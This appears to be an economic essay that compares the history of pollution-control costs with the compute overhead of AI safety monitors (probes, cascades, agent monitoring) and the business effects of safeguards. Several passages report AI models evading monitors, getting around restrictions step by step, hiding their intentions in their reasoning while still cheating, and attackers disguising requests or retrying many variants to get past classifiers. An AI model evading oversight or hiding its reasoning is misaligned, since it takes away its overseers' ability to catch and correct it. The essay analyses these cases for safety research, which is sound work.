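The earlier Cournot example with three firms shows how much of the lost business might go to rivals. When one firm's unit cost rose by 10%, its sales fell from 15 units to 12, while its two rivals' combined sales rose from 30 to 32. Two of the three lost units therefore went to firms without the safeguard, which in carbon markets would be called a leakage rate of 67%. The third was no longer bought because the price rose.

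Leakage affects safety and the climate differently. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, but most of the queries a careful developer loses over price would be harmless with or without a filter. The few people who want help with a weapon have a reason to look for an unguarded model even if it costs more. A careful developer that charges more could therefore lose a lot of ordinary business with little increase in misuse.

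## Did pollution-control costs spur innovation and fall over time?

Pollution rules have led firms to find cheaper ways of complying. The cost of building a sulphur scrubber, for example, fell by about half in 20 years. But the savings have seldom covered the full cost of the rules. An AI developer with an expensive safeguard therefore has some reason to expect its cost disadvantage to shrink, but much less reason to expect it to become an advantage.

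### Two versions of the Porter hypothesis

In a 1991 essay in *Scientific American*, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School suggested that environmental rules could spur a country's firms to innovate and so help them compete with foreign ones. In 1997, Jaffe and Palmer pointed out in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* that the "Porter hypothesis" had come to mean several different things, and they distinguished the weak form from the strong one.

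The weak form follows from the ordinary assumption that firms try to maximise profit. Suppose a rule makes a power company spend $3 million a year on running a scrubber. Research that cuts this bill by a tenth is worth $300,000 a year to the company, whereas before the rule it was worth nothing. The company therefore does more of this research. It is still worse off than before the rule, because it pays $2.7 million a year plus the cost of the research.

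The strong form assumes that firms overlook some profitable opportunities because managers have limited time and tend to keep methods that work. A new rule forces them to look again at their products and processes, and they may find savings larger than the cost of complying. Supporters mostly relied on individual cases, such as DuPont's development of a less harmful substitute for CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer.

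The standard objection is that a rule can only remove options, because a firm would already have taken any step that raised its profits. That is too strong if managers overlook some of those steps, but even then, the savings they missed must cover the cost of the rule and be savings that nobody would have found without it. The economist Richard Schmalensee also argued that a firm may fund compliance research by giving up other research that would have earned more.

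### Do rules lead to more research?

Jaffe and Palmer followed American manufacturing industries over time and found that when an industry's spending on pollution control rose, its research spending rose soon afterwards. They found little sign that the industry obtained more patents.

That doesn't necessarily mean the research failed. Jaffe and Palmer counted all of an industry's patents, so a few extra pollution-control patents would have been hard to detect. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) also points out that specialist suppliers make many pollution-control inventions, so the patents may not belong to the regulated industry.

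*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) better isolates the effect of a rule. The EU's carbon market covers only industrial sites above a certain size, so two firms with similar resources and patenting records can face different rules if one runs a large plant and the other runs several small ones. In its first five years, the market increased low-carbon patenting by an estimated 36.2% among the 3,428 regulated firms that the researchers could match with similar unregulated ones, and by an estimated 9.1% across all 5,500 regulated firms in their data. Patenting of other technologies also rose slightly, so the low-carbon research did not seem to displace other work.

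Permit prices averaged about €10 a tonne over those years, so this was a sizeable response to a modest cost. But the regulated firms held a small share of all patents, and the scheme raised total European low-carbon patenting by less than 1%. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also examined 12,000 firms that were likely to supply or buy low-carbon technology, and found no convincing evidence of an effect on them.

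These results support the weak form. The strong form holds only if firms earned enough from their innovations to cover the cost of the rules, and Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded in their 2017 review that the benefits did not appear large enough. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that modest rules tended not to weaken firms, which is a little more encouraging but does not show that the rules made firms better off.

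### How a scrubber works

Most coal contains sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when a power plant burns it. The gas irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. In the most common type of scrubber, the exhaust passes through a tower where it meets a wet limestone mixture. The sulphur dioxide reacts with the limestone to form a solid, which the plant either throws away or turns into gypsum to sell. New scrubbers routinely remove 95% or more of the sulphur dioxide.

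In 1976, a scrubber for a plant that burned high-sulphur coal cost about $254 per kilowatt of generating capacity to build, or $127 million for a 500-megawatt plant, in 1997 dollars. Scrubbers also need limestone, electricity, staff and repairs. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) puts the average operating and maintenance cost at $3.05 million a year, in 1982 dollars.

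Early scrubbers were expensive to run partly because they kept breaking down. Acidic liquid corroded them, and solids built up inside until workers had to clear them out with shovels, jackhammers or dynamite. An expert told Taylor and colleagues about one power company that regularly shut down part of its scrubber and used about 40 people per shift to repair it within 24 hours.

### How quickly the cost fell

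Engineers often describe falling costs with a learning curve:

cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the total amount of the technology that firms have built or used so far, *a* is the cost when *x* equals 1, and *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. Each time *x* doubles, the cost falls by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−*b*), which engineers call the learning rate.

Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004), in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis*, estimated a learning rate of 11% for the capital cost of scrubbers. They compared designs from different years for removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a standard plant's exhaust. Taylor and colleagues report a learning rate of 17% for running costs, based on 88 American plants that had each used a scrubber for at least 12 years. The table shows what these rates imply.

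| Total use so far, compared with the start | Capital cost (start = 100) | Running cost (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 89 | 83 |
| 4 times | 79 | 69 |
| 16 times | 63 | 47 |
| 64 times | 50 | 33 |

The two columns measure use differently, so the costs in a row do not come from the same date. The capital cost column measures use by the scrubber capacity built worldwide, while the running cost column measures it by the electricity generated by American plants with scrubbers.

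The savings come quickly at first and then slow, because each doubling of total use requires as much new use as all earlier use combined. If plants used scrubbers equally heavily every year, running costs would fall by 17% in the second year. The next 17% fall would take two more years, and the one after that would take four. Capital costs followed a similar pattern, falling mostly before 1990 and then beginning to level out.

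Better control of the chemistry and more durable materials made scrubbers cheaper and more reliable. In the late 1970s, power companies typically had their boiler operators run the scrubbers, but in the 1980s they began to hire chemical engineers or train specialist operators. *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) explains that such experience lowered the running costs of existing scrubbers, while only plants that bought new ones saved on capital costs.

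Equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust had a similar history, and its capital cost fell by 12% per doubling. Its catalyst wears out, so it is partly a recurring cost. Over ten years, catalyst prices fell by half and catalysts came to last much longer.

The exact learning rates are uncertain because Rubin and colleagues had few data points and could not separate the effect of experience from that of research or competition between suppliers. Popp cites a 1998 study by Allen Bellas that found no significant technological progress in scrubbers installed by 1992, but Bellas measured progress only by the passage of time. Popp used patents instead and found that they reduced scrubbers' running costs. Four years after it was granted, an average pre-1990 patent saved each plant with a new scrubber about $4,077 a year.

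That is only 0.13% of the average running cost, but many plants benefited. Popp calculates that one such patent was worth about $6 million to the industry over the life of its scrubbers, while American firms spent around $1.5 million on research for each patent of any kind. The innovation therefore seems to have repaid its research cost several times over. Plants still had to build scrubbers and spend millions of dollars a year running them, so the innovation didn't repay the cost of the rule.

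### What the rules rewarded

London power stations used scrubbers as early as 1926, and the US government began funding research on sulphur pollution in 1955. Yet before 1970, inventors worldwide filed at most four successful US patent applications a year for sulphur dioxide control. After Congress required national air-quality standards in 1970, they never filed fewer than 76 a year. Taylor and colleagues found that regulation, including rules that firms expected, explained the pattern of patenting far better than public research spending did.

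The kind of rule also affected what inventors improved. A 1977 law required most new coal plants to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Plants gained nothing by removing more, so they had reason to want cheaper scrubbers but not more effective ones. Of the scrubbers installed under this rule, 44% were rated at exactly 90% and only 17% were rated higher. Popp found that patents from before 1990 lowered running costs but had almost no effect on how much pollution scrubbers removed.

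In 1990, Congress replaced the 90% requirement with a market in permits. Suppose a plant's coal would release 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year without a scrubber. Raising the removal rate from 90% to 95% would prevent another 2,500 tons. That would be worth nothing to the plant under the old rule, but $250,000 a year with permits at $100 a ton. Among scrubbers that began operating in the 1990s outside the old rules, 73% removed at least 95% of the sulphur dioxide. Popp estimates that each year's new patents in that decade raised the removal rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and running costs continued to fall.

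Taylor and colleagues give the permit market less credit for innovation. The best scrubbers could already remove 95% of sulfur dioxide by 1989, and patenting declined under the market. These findings are compatible with Popp's if power companies didn't buy the better scrubbers until they could earn money from them. The improvement Popp found may not have lasted, since Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite later research that found it only in the market's early years.

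### Were the costs lower than regulators expected?

Regulators usually leave future inventions out of their cost forecasts, so if innovation lowers costs substantially, the forecasts should be too high. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with outcomes for 28 rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

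Much of this difference arose because firms removed less pollution than expected, not because technology became cheaper. Suppose a regulator expects firms to remove 100,000 tons of a pollutant at $200 a ton, for a total of $20 million. If firms remove only 60,000 tons at the same unit cost, they spend $12 million. The forecast was far too high even though nobody found a cheaper method, and the air is dirtier than the regulator promised. For rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal workplace safety agency, the forecast cost per unit was too low about as often as it was too high.

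A 1999 draft of *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, describes some of these cases. Operators of coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, spent far less than expected on a 1976 workplace rule, mainly because many didn't fully comply. In a vehicle inspection programme, repairs cost slightly more than forecast and reduced emissions much less than forecast. An AI developer's safety bill could similarly fall if it ran a safeguard on fewer queries than planned.

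Innovation had a clearer effect under rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits. Regulators consistently overestimated the unit costs of these rules. In the sulphur market, they expected scrubbers to remove 80% to 85% of the gas, but typical scrubbers removed about 95%. If a scrubber's yearly cost stays the same, raising the removal rate from 85% to 95% reduces the cost per ton removed by about 11%. Cheaper rail transport also helped by lowering the price of low-sulphur coal from the western states.

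These counts cover only rules that someone studied afterwards, which may not be typical. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) later examined 13 major EPA rules and found that for nearly 70% of them, firms complied in substantially different ways than the agency had expected. A cost forecast based on today's equipment can therefore be wrong even if it prices that equipment correctly.

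### Why some of the running cost remains

Chemistry limits how cheap limestone scrubbing can become. Each molecule of sulphur dioxide reacts with one unit of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of limestone, and that unit weighs about 1.56 times as much as the molecule. Removing a ton of the gas therefore takes at least about 1.56 tons of calcium carbonate, however experienced the plant's operators are.

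Carbon capture has a similar limit on energy. It separates carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust so that the operator can store it underground. Mixed gases do not separate on their own, and the least energy needed to extract one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide is roughly

*R* × *T* × ln(1/*x*)

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *x* is the fraction of the exhaust that is carbon dioxide. For exhaust at 40°C with 12% carbon dioxide, this comes to about 35 kilowatt-hours per tonne. If a coal plant emits one tonne for every 1,000 kilowatt-hours it generates, capture would take at least 3.5% of its output. The actual share is higher, because the gas becomes harder to extract as its concentration falls. Operators also use energy to heat the chemicals that absorb the carbon dioxide, and to compress it for storage.

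Rubin and colleagues describe a climate model that applied a 12% learning rate to the capital cost of carbon capture. In one scenario, this lowered the 2050 carbon tax needed to meet a climate target by 67%. They also warn that early learning rates are unlikely to last indefinitely. The simple learning curve has no minimum, so it predicts a cost close to zero if the technology is used enough.

Suppose instead that a running cost starts at 100, of which 40 is a physical minimum, and that experience reduces only the other 60. With a 17% learning rate, the total falls to about 68 after four doublings, compared with 47 if there were no minimum. After ten doublings it is still 49, compared with 16 without the minimum.

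### What decides whether a recurring cost falls

The first scrubbers could become much cheaper because a lot of their running cost came from blockages and repairs. A plant that already spends most of its scrubber budget on limestone has less to gain from experience, because chemistry determines the minimum amount of limestone it needs. The potential savings therefore depend on how far today's cost exceeds the physical minimum. An AI safeguard also needs some computation, but no similarly simple law determines how much.

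Firms also need a reason to make the safeguard cheaper instead of avoiding it. Popp cites an estimate that 55% of the emissions reduction in 1995, the first year of the sulphur market, came from switching fuels, mostly to low-sulphur coal. Demand for scrubbers was lower than suppliers had expected, and they cut back their research. A developer with a voluntary AI safeguard can avoid its cost even more easily, by running it less often.

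The effect on competition depends on whether improvements spread. Scrubber suppliers sold to many power companies, and from 1973 the EPA paid for a conference where operators, suppliers and researchers exchanged ideas. In a study of nitrogen oxide controls, Popp found that American inventors also built on earlier foreign patents.

This sharing can put the first firms to adopt a safeguard at a disadvantage, because they pay the highest costs and gain the experience that makes it cheaper for everyone else. With a 17% learning rate, a firm that waits for four doublings starts with less than half the first firm's initial running cost. An AI developer could prevent this by keeping its improvements secret, but then its rivals would have less reason to adopt the safeguard, and the cost gap between them could last longer.

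Finally, lower costs may lead regulators to demand more. The learning rates for scrubbers compare equipment that does the same job, so they leave out any increase in a firm's costs from stricter standards. In 1987, the EPA told companies applying for permits to start with the most effective pollution controls available and to justify anything weaker. Firms that expect such tightening may be reluctant to innovate, which economists call the ratchet effect. Popp mentions this possibility but does not test it. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless favor reviewing standards regularly, perhaps every five years, with the expectation that they will tighten as technology improves, because this gives inventors a continuing reason to work on the problem.

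A company can also tighten its own standards. If an AI developer halves the cost of a check and then runs it on twice as much of its inference, its spending on the check stays the same, so a rival with no safeguard keeps the same cost advantage even though the technology has improved.

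## Is AI safety overhead falling, or will a gap between firms remain?

The compute overhead of screening chats for weapons requests has fallen much faster than the cost of scrubbing sulphur did. Anthropic's estimates fell from 23.7% in early 2025 to about 1% in January 2026, mostly because of two techniques, the probe and the cascade. Monitoring AI agents is harder, and OpenAI still estimated the overhead for that at about 20% in August 2026.

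### How probes and cascades save compute

For every token a language model processes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to score how likely the text is to be harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

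In a cascade, the expensive check runs only on what the cheap one flags. The safety overhead is then

overhead = (*c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂) / *g*

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, *g* is the cost of generating the answer, and *f* is the escalation rate, the fraction of traffic that goes on to the second check. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so *f* is close to the first check's false-alarm rate.

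Suppose an answer uses 100 units of compute, a good classifier uses 25 and a probe uses 0.1. Running the classifier on everything gives an overhead of 25%. If the probe runs first and escalates 5% of traffic to the classifier, the overhead is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%. If it escalates 20%, the overhead is 5.1%. When the first check uses almost no compute, the overhead depends mostly on how often it escalates and how much compute each escalation uses.

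These compute figures come from Anthropic's 2025 work on monitors that need little compute, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes and classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking help with biological weapons. The figure for the probe is illustrative. The simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt and did worse than the smallest classifier, because a few dangerous sentences barely change the average of a long document. A better version kept a running score that gave half the weight to the newest token, and used the highest value of that score. It performed about as well as a classifier that needs 2% to 9% of the main model's compute.

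The researchers also tested cascades in which their cheap detectors ran first and the largest model second. The best combinations cut the cost by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. But the attacks in their test data came from people who were trying to beat other defences. A cascade could be easier to beat than the largest model alone, because a prompt that fools the cheap detector never reaches the larger model.

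### How Anthropic got from 23.7% to about 1%

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a cascade against people who were trying to break it. Anthropic's earlier classifiers read the prompt and the answer separately, and testers had learned to disguise requests so that neither one looked harmful by itself. The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt, and used it alone. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities but took 50% more compute. The researchers then built a cascade of two classifiers, and finally used a probe as the first stage.

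| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The reduction relative to the previous generation is about 29-fold.

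The cascade formula explains the final step well. If the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the cascade of two uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the average to 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches what the researchers report. The previous step, from the exchange classifier to the cascade of two, reduced compute by a factor of 5.4. More than half of that reduction came from a newer, more efficient classifier model, which by itself cut compute threefold.

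Anthropic estimates the overhead at roughly 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4, but the researchers tested it on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, for a month from 1 December 2025. If Sonnet needs a third as much compute as Opus, the overhead for Sonnet is about 3%.

During that month the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic reports as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in early 2025. But the last-generation classifiers refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer comparison, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. Most of the drop in refusals therefore came before the probe.

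The security results are encouraging but based on very few vulnerabilities. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, that many attempts would be expected to find between three and four. Even at that rate, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, if attempts were independent. No tester found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. The cheaper system is probably no weaker than the old one, but showing that it is stronger would take more testing.

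### Google's probes for Gemini

Cyberattack requests are harder to screen for than weapons requests, because they can look like ordinary programming or legitimate security work. Google DeepMind tested probes on this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probe it selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify each prompt. The table compares this probe with a simple averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier.

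| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that an AI model had disguised | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
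| Weighted error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error overstates how well all three catch attacks. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare and developers want to avoid blocking normal customers. The selected probe missed one in twelve undisguised attacks and more than two in five disguised ones.

A cascade that sent the probe's 8% least confident prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The researchers also found that a cascade could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini.

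An independent comparison shows why a detector that uses little compute is more useful as a first stage than as the only check. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested four probes and two text classifiers on answers from the same open-weight model. They set each detector's threshold to aim for false alarms on 1% of safe answers. One of the probes and a specially trained text classifier both caught 92.8% of harmful answers, but in the final test the probe raised false alarms on 6.8% of safe answers, versus 0.2% for the classifier. A service that blocked everything the probe flagged would annoy many customers. In a cascade, that 6.8% would go to a second check instead, and if the check used 25% as much compute as generating the answer, this would add only 1.7% to compute.

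### What pushes the overhead back up

Longer tasks give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flags one step in 1,000, and errors are independent across steps, it wrongly flags about 1% of ten-step tasks but 63% of 1,000-step tasks. If every alarm triggers a compute-heavy review of the whole task, most long tasks will get one. The developer can make the probe less sensitive, but then it misses more real problems.

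Reviewing only the step that triggered an alert may not be enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods and sometimes got around restrictions through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal access, added a monitor that follows the whole task, and then restored limited access.

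**Covering more kinds of risk** also adds alarms. Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Google's probes cover cyberattacks. A developer can run many probes on the same activations with almost no extra compute, but their false alarms add up. If four probes each escalated a different 5.5% of traffic, together they would escalate 22%, and an overhead of 1% would become about 4%. Cyber probes might each escalate more than 5.5%, because they often confuse security work with attacks.

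Attackers adapt to each defence, a problem scrubber engineers did not face because the chemistry of sulphur dioxide stays the same. The exchange classifier's extra 50% of compute went towards countering one round of new attacks. Compute savings since then have been far larger, but another round could require a bigger second-stage classifier or a more sensitive first stage. Google's researchers warn that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attacks designed against the defence itself.

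Internal monitoring increases the amount of compute that safeguards cover, even if the percentage overhead stays the same. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet its new monitoring and security rules, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Internal monitoring affects competition mainly by leaving less money and fewer chips for research.

### Why 20% and 1% are compatible

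OpenAI's monitoring is already a cascade with activation detectors at the front, so an outdated design doesn't seem to explain its 20%. The difference probably comes from what happens after an alarm.

If Anthropic's probe adds no compute, an overhead of 1% and an escalation rate of 5.5% imply that the second check takes about 18% as much compute as producing the exchange it reviews. OpenAI has not published its escalation rate. If it were also 5.5%, an overhead of 20% would mean that investigating a flagged piece of work took about 3.6 times as much compute as the work itself.

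That is plausible, because OpenAI's investigators have a much harder task than Anthropic's classifier. The classifier has to recognise dangerous weapons information in a conversation, while the investigators have to work out whether an agent had permission for what it did, which can mean reading back through hours of instructions, tool results and reasoning.

OpenAI may also need larger models for monitoring. In the forum discussion *OpenAI how we monitor internal coding agents*, a commenter writing as part of the team favoured using mainly the company's most powerful models as monitors. The commenter added that several different monitors, including older models, check every task.

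OpenAI's overhead could still fall. The company expanded the system within weeks of a serious incident, and its 20% overhead is close to that of Anthropic's chat classifiers when they started. Fewer false alarms would save compute immediately. But the overhead will be hard to get near 1% as long as investigations require reading and reasoning about a long history.

### Cheaper inference lowers the bill, not the ratio

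The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across tests and performance levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold per year.

Prices look different if we follow product tiers instead of a fixed level of performance. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the price of economy models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no clear downward trend. Developers kept replacing their flagships with better models, and models that reason before answering cost far more.

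Cheaper chips and software reduce the cost of both safeguards and the answers themselves. If an answer costs 1 cent to produce and its safeguards cost 0.2 cents, a tenfold fall in both costs brings them to 0.1 and 0.02 cents, and the overhead stays at 20%. The cost gap with a rival without safeguards also shrinks tenfold, but competition will probably have pushed down the price and profit on each answer too. In the earlier Cournot example, lost sales depended on the gap relative to the profit per unit, so if both shrink by the same proportion, the careful developer is no better off.

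Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that inference costs may be a less lasting burden than they seem, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. That is a good reason to expect a fixed task to become affordable, but the argument is weaker when two developers are competing and both benefit from the same fall in costs.

Even the dollar cost of safeguards may not fall. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. It also estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a task uses 30 times as many, the task costs three times as much, and so does a safeguard that adds a fixed percentage to that cost.

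Safety overhead falls as a share of the main model's cost if the safeguard needs only a fixed level of ability while the main model keeps growing. According to *The Price of Progress*, the price of running frontier models has risen 3-fold to 18-fold per year. If both prices change at the low end of the paper's ranges, the check becomes 5 times cheaper and the main model 3 times more expensive in a year, and a 20% overhead falls to 1.3%. Recognising a request for weapons information may be this kind of fixed task. Judging the work of an increasingly capable agent probably isn't, so the monitor may have to grow with the agent.

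### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested how useful this text is to a monitor in 24 environments. It found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor.

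This creates a cost that no cascade can remove. A large model does more computation inside its layers for each token, so it can solve a problem with less written reasoning. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor. But the smaller model uses more inference compute overall, as the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax.

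As a hypothetical example, suppose the smaller model costs a quarter as much per token but needs six times as many tokens. Each answer then costs 50% more, and running a monitor would add to that overhead. The evidence behind the trade-off is still limited, because OpenAI trained each size of model only once and measured ability on mathematics, science and coding. The smaller model may also be slower, which some customers would mind more than the price.

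In preliminary results, OpenAI found a cheaper option for some cases. After a model has answered, the monitor can ask it a follow-up question, such as whether it did anything suspicious, and read the reasoning it produces in response. The developer pays for this extra reasoning only when it wants a closer look, so follow-up questions would fit well in the second stage of a cascade.

The term "monitorability tax" originally meant the performance a developer might give up by not training a model's reasoning to look well behaved. *CoT Monitoring*, the March 2025 OpenAI paper that used it this way, found that with too much of that training, models learned to hide their intentions and still cheated. A developer that holds back on this training doesn't pay more for each query.

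Written reasoning may be getting less reliable for monitoring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, which was good news for monitoring. In September 2026, however, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

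Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three reasons in *An Alien Mind* why chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less effective. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their thinking. Pachocki hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that read activations. This could keep safety overhead down if it works, but otherwise developers may need longer investigations to catch the same problems.

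A change in model design could create a much larger cost gap between firms than any monitor has. OpenAI's Astra partly uses recurrent depth, which passes information through the same layers several times without writing anything out in between. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which models of this kind matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. OpenAI says it limited the method so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

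If a rival halved its compute by giving up readable reasoning, a developer that kept its model's reasoning readable would pay twice as much for the same answer. Even a 20% saving for the rival would leave the careful developer with costs 25% higher, which is more than OpenAI's monitoring overhead. The savings in commercial models could be smaller than in the studies, but the cost of keeping reasoning readable may well grow.

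### Do the savings spread?

Methods for reducing safeguard compute have already spread between companies. Google's researchers tested the running-score probe that Anthropic had published, built better designs from other groups' ideas, and published them as a guide for other developers. OpenAI has released many of its tests for monitorability, along with the code for scoring them, but held back some that depend on private data.

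Companies also share finished classifiers. Guan and colleagues at Peking University used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard without further training. It caught 94.8% of harmful answers while the main model was still writing them, usually within the first few per cent of the text, and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers. The classifier has 4 billion parameters and the model it monitored has 32 billion, so checking every token would add very roughly an eighth to compute. That is far more than 1%, but a small company can use the classifier without a safety research team.

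Probes are harder to share than classifiers. Each probe works with one model's activations, so a developer has to train its own and repeat the testing when the model changes. Google found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as on short ones. Its published designs avoid most of that expense, but human testing like Anthropic's is still a fixed cost that takes up more of a small developer's budget. A company that can use another developer's model only through an API usually can't see the activations, so it has to pay for a text classifier if it wants its own check.

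Published methods can therefore bring careful developers' costs closer together. A firm with a 24% overhead that switches to a published system with a 1% overhead removes almost all of its disadvantage against the firm that invented the system. Its costs are still 1% higher than those of a rival with no safeguard. In the three-firm Cournot example, a 1% gap barely changed the careful firm's market share, while a 20% gap reduced it by more than a third. Probes that need little compute have brought chat screening close to the 1% case, but a developer whose agent monitoring adds 20% to its compute could be nearer the 20% case.

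Cheaper methods also reduce what a rival without safeguards would have to spend to add them. But if the rival cares only about cost, it still has no reason to do so, because even a 1% overhead is more than it pays now.

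## Have safeguards cost AI developers customers?

In 2026, some businesses held back from using Anthropic's most capable public model because of its safeguards. They objected mainly to Anthropic storing their data, while individual users complained about having their requests sent to a weaker model. Neither complaint had much to do with compute overhead. Anthropic's accounts do not show how much revenue it lost, because several other things that affect sales changed in the same months.

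### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with two safeguards that customers were likely to notice. One was a set of classifiers that passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers).

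The other was a data rule. Some business customers had zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store prompts or answers after processing a request. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep all prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days. Customers could keep zero retention for older models, so they had to choose between their usual privacy terms and Anthropic's best model. Nothing changed for people on consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

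Anthropic wanted the data so it could detect attacks spread over many requests, such as sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question. If each version has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work. A system that checks each message and then deletes it may miss the pattern, but one with a month of records can detect it. Anthropic's staff could read a conversation only if the safety system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked them to in writing.

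### Who objected

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of its launch, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), which cites The Verge. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explains that Microsoft feared customer data and company details could reach a rival if Anthropic's safety system flagged them for investigation. Microsoft still sold the model through its subsidiary GitHub (2026), which added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on launch day and warned users that, unlike Copilot's other Claude models, it required data retention.

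It is hard to say how much business Anthropic lost at Microsoft. The ban was temporary, and Microsoft had separately decided to end its employees' licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 30 June, so lower use after that date would be poor evidence about retention.

The classifiers annoyed some users. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user complained that every ordinary task eventually dropped to Opus. Another said an overactive content filter made Fable unusable. These comments show that the problem existed, but not how common it was.

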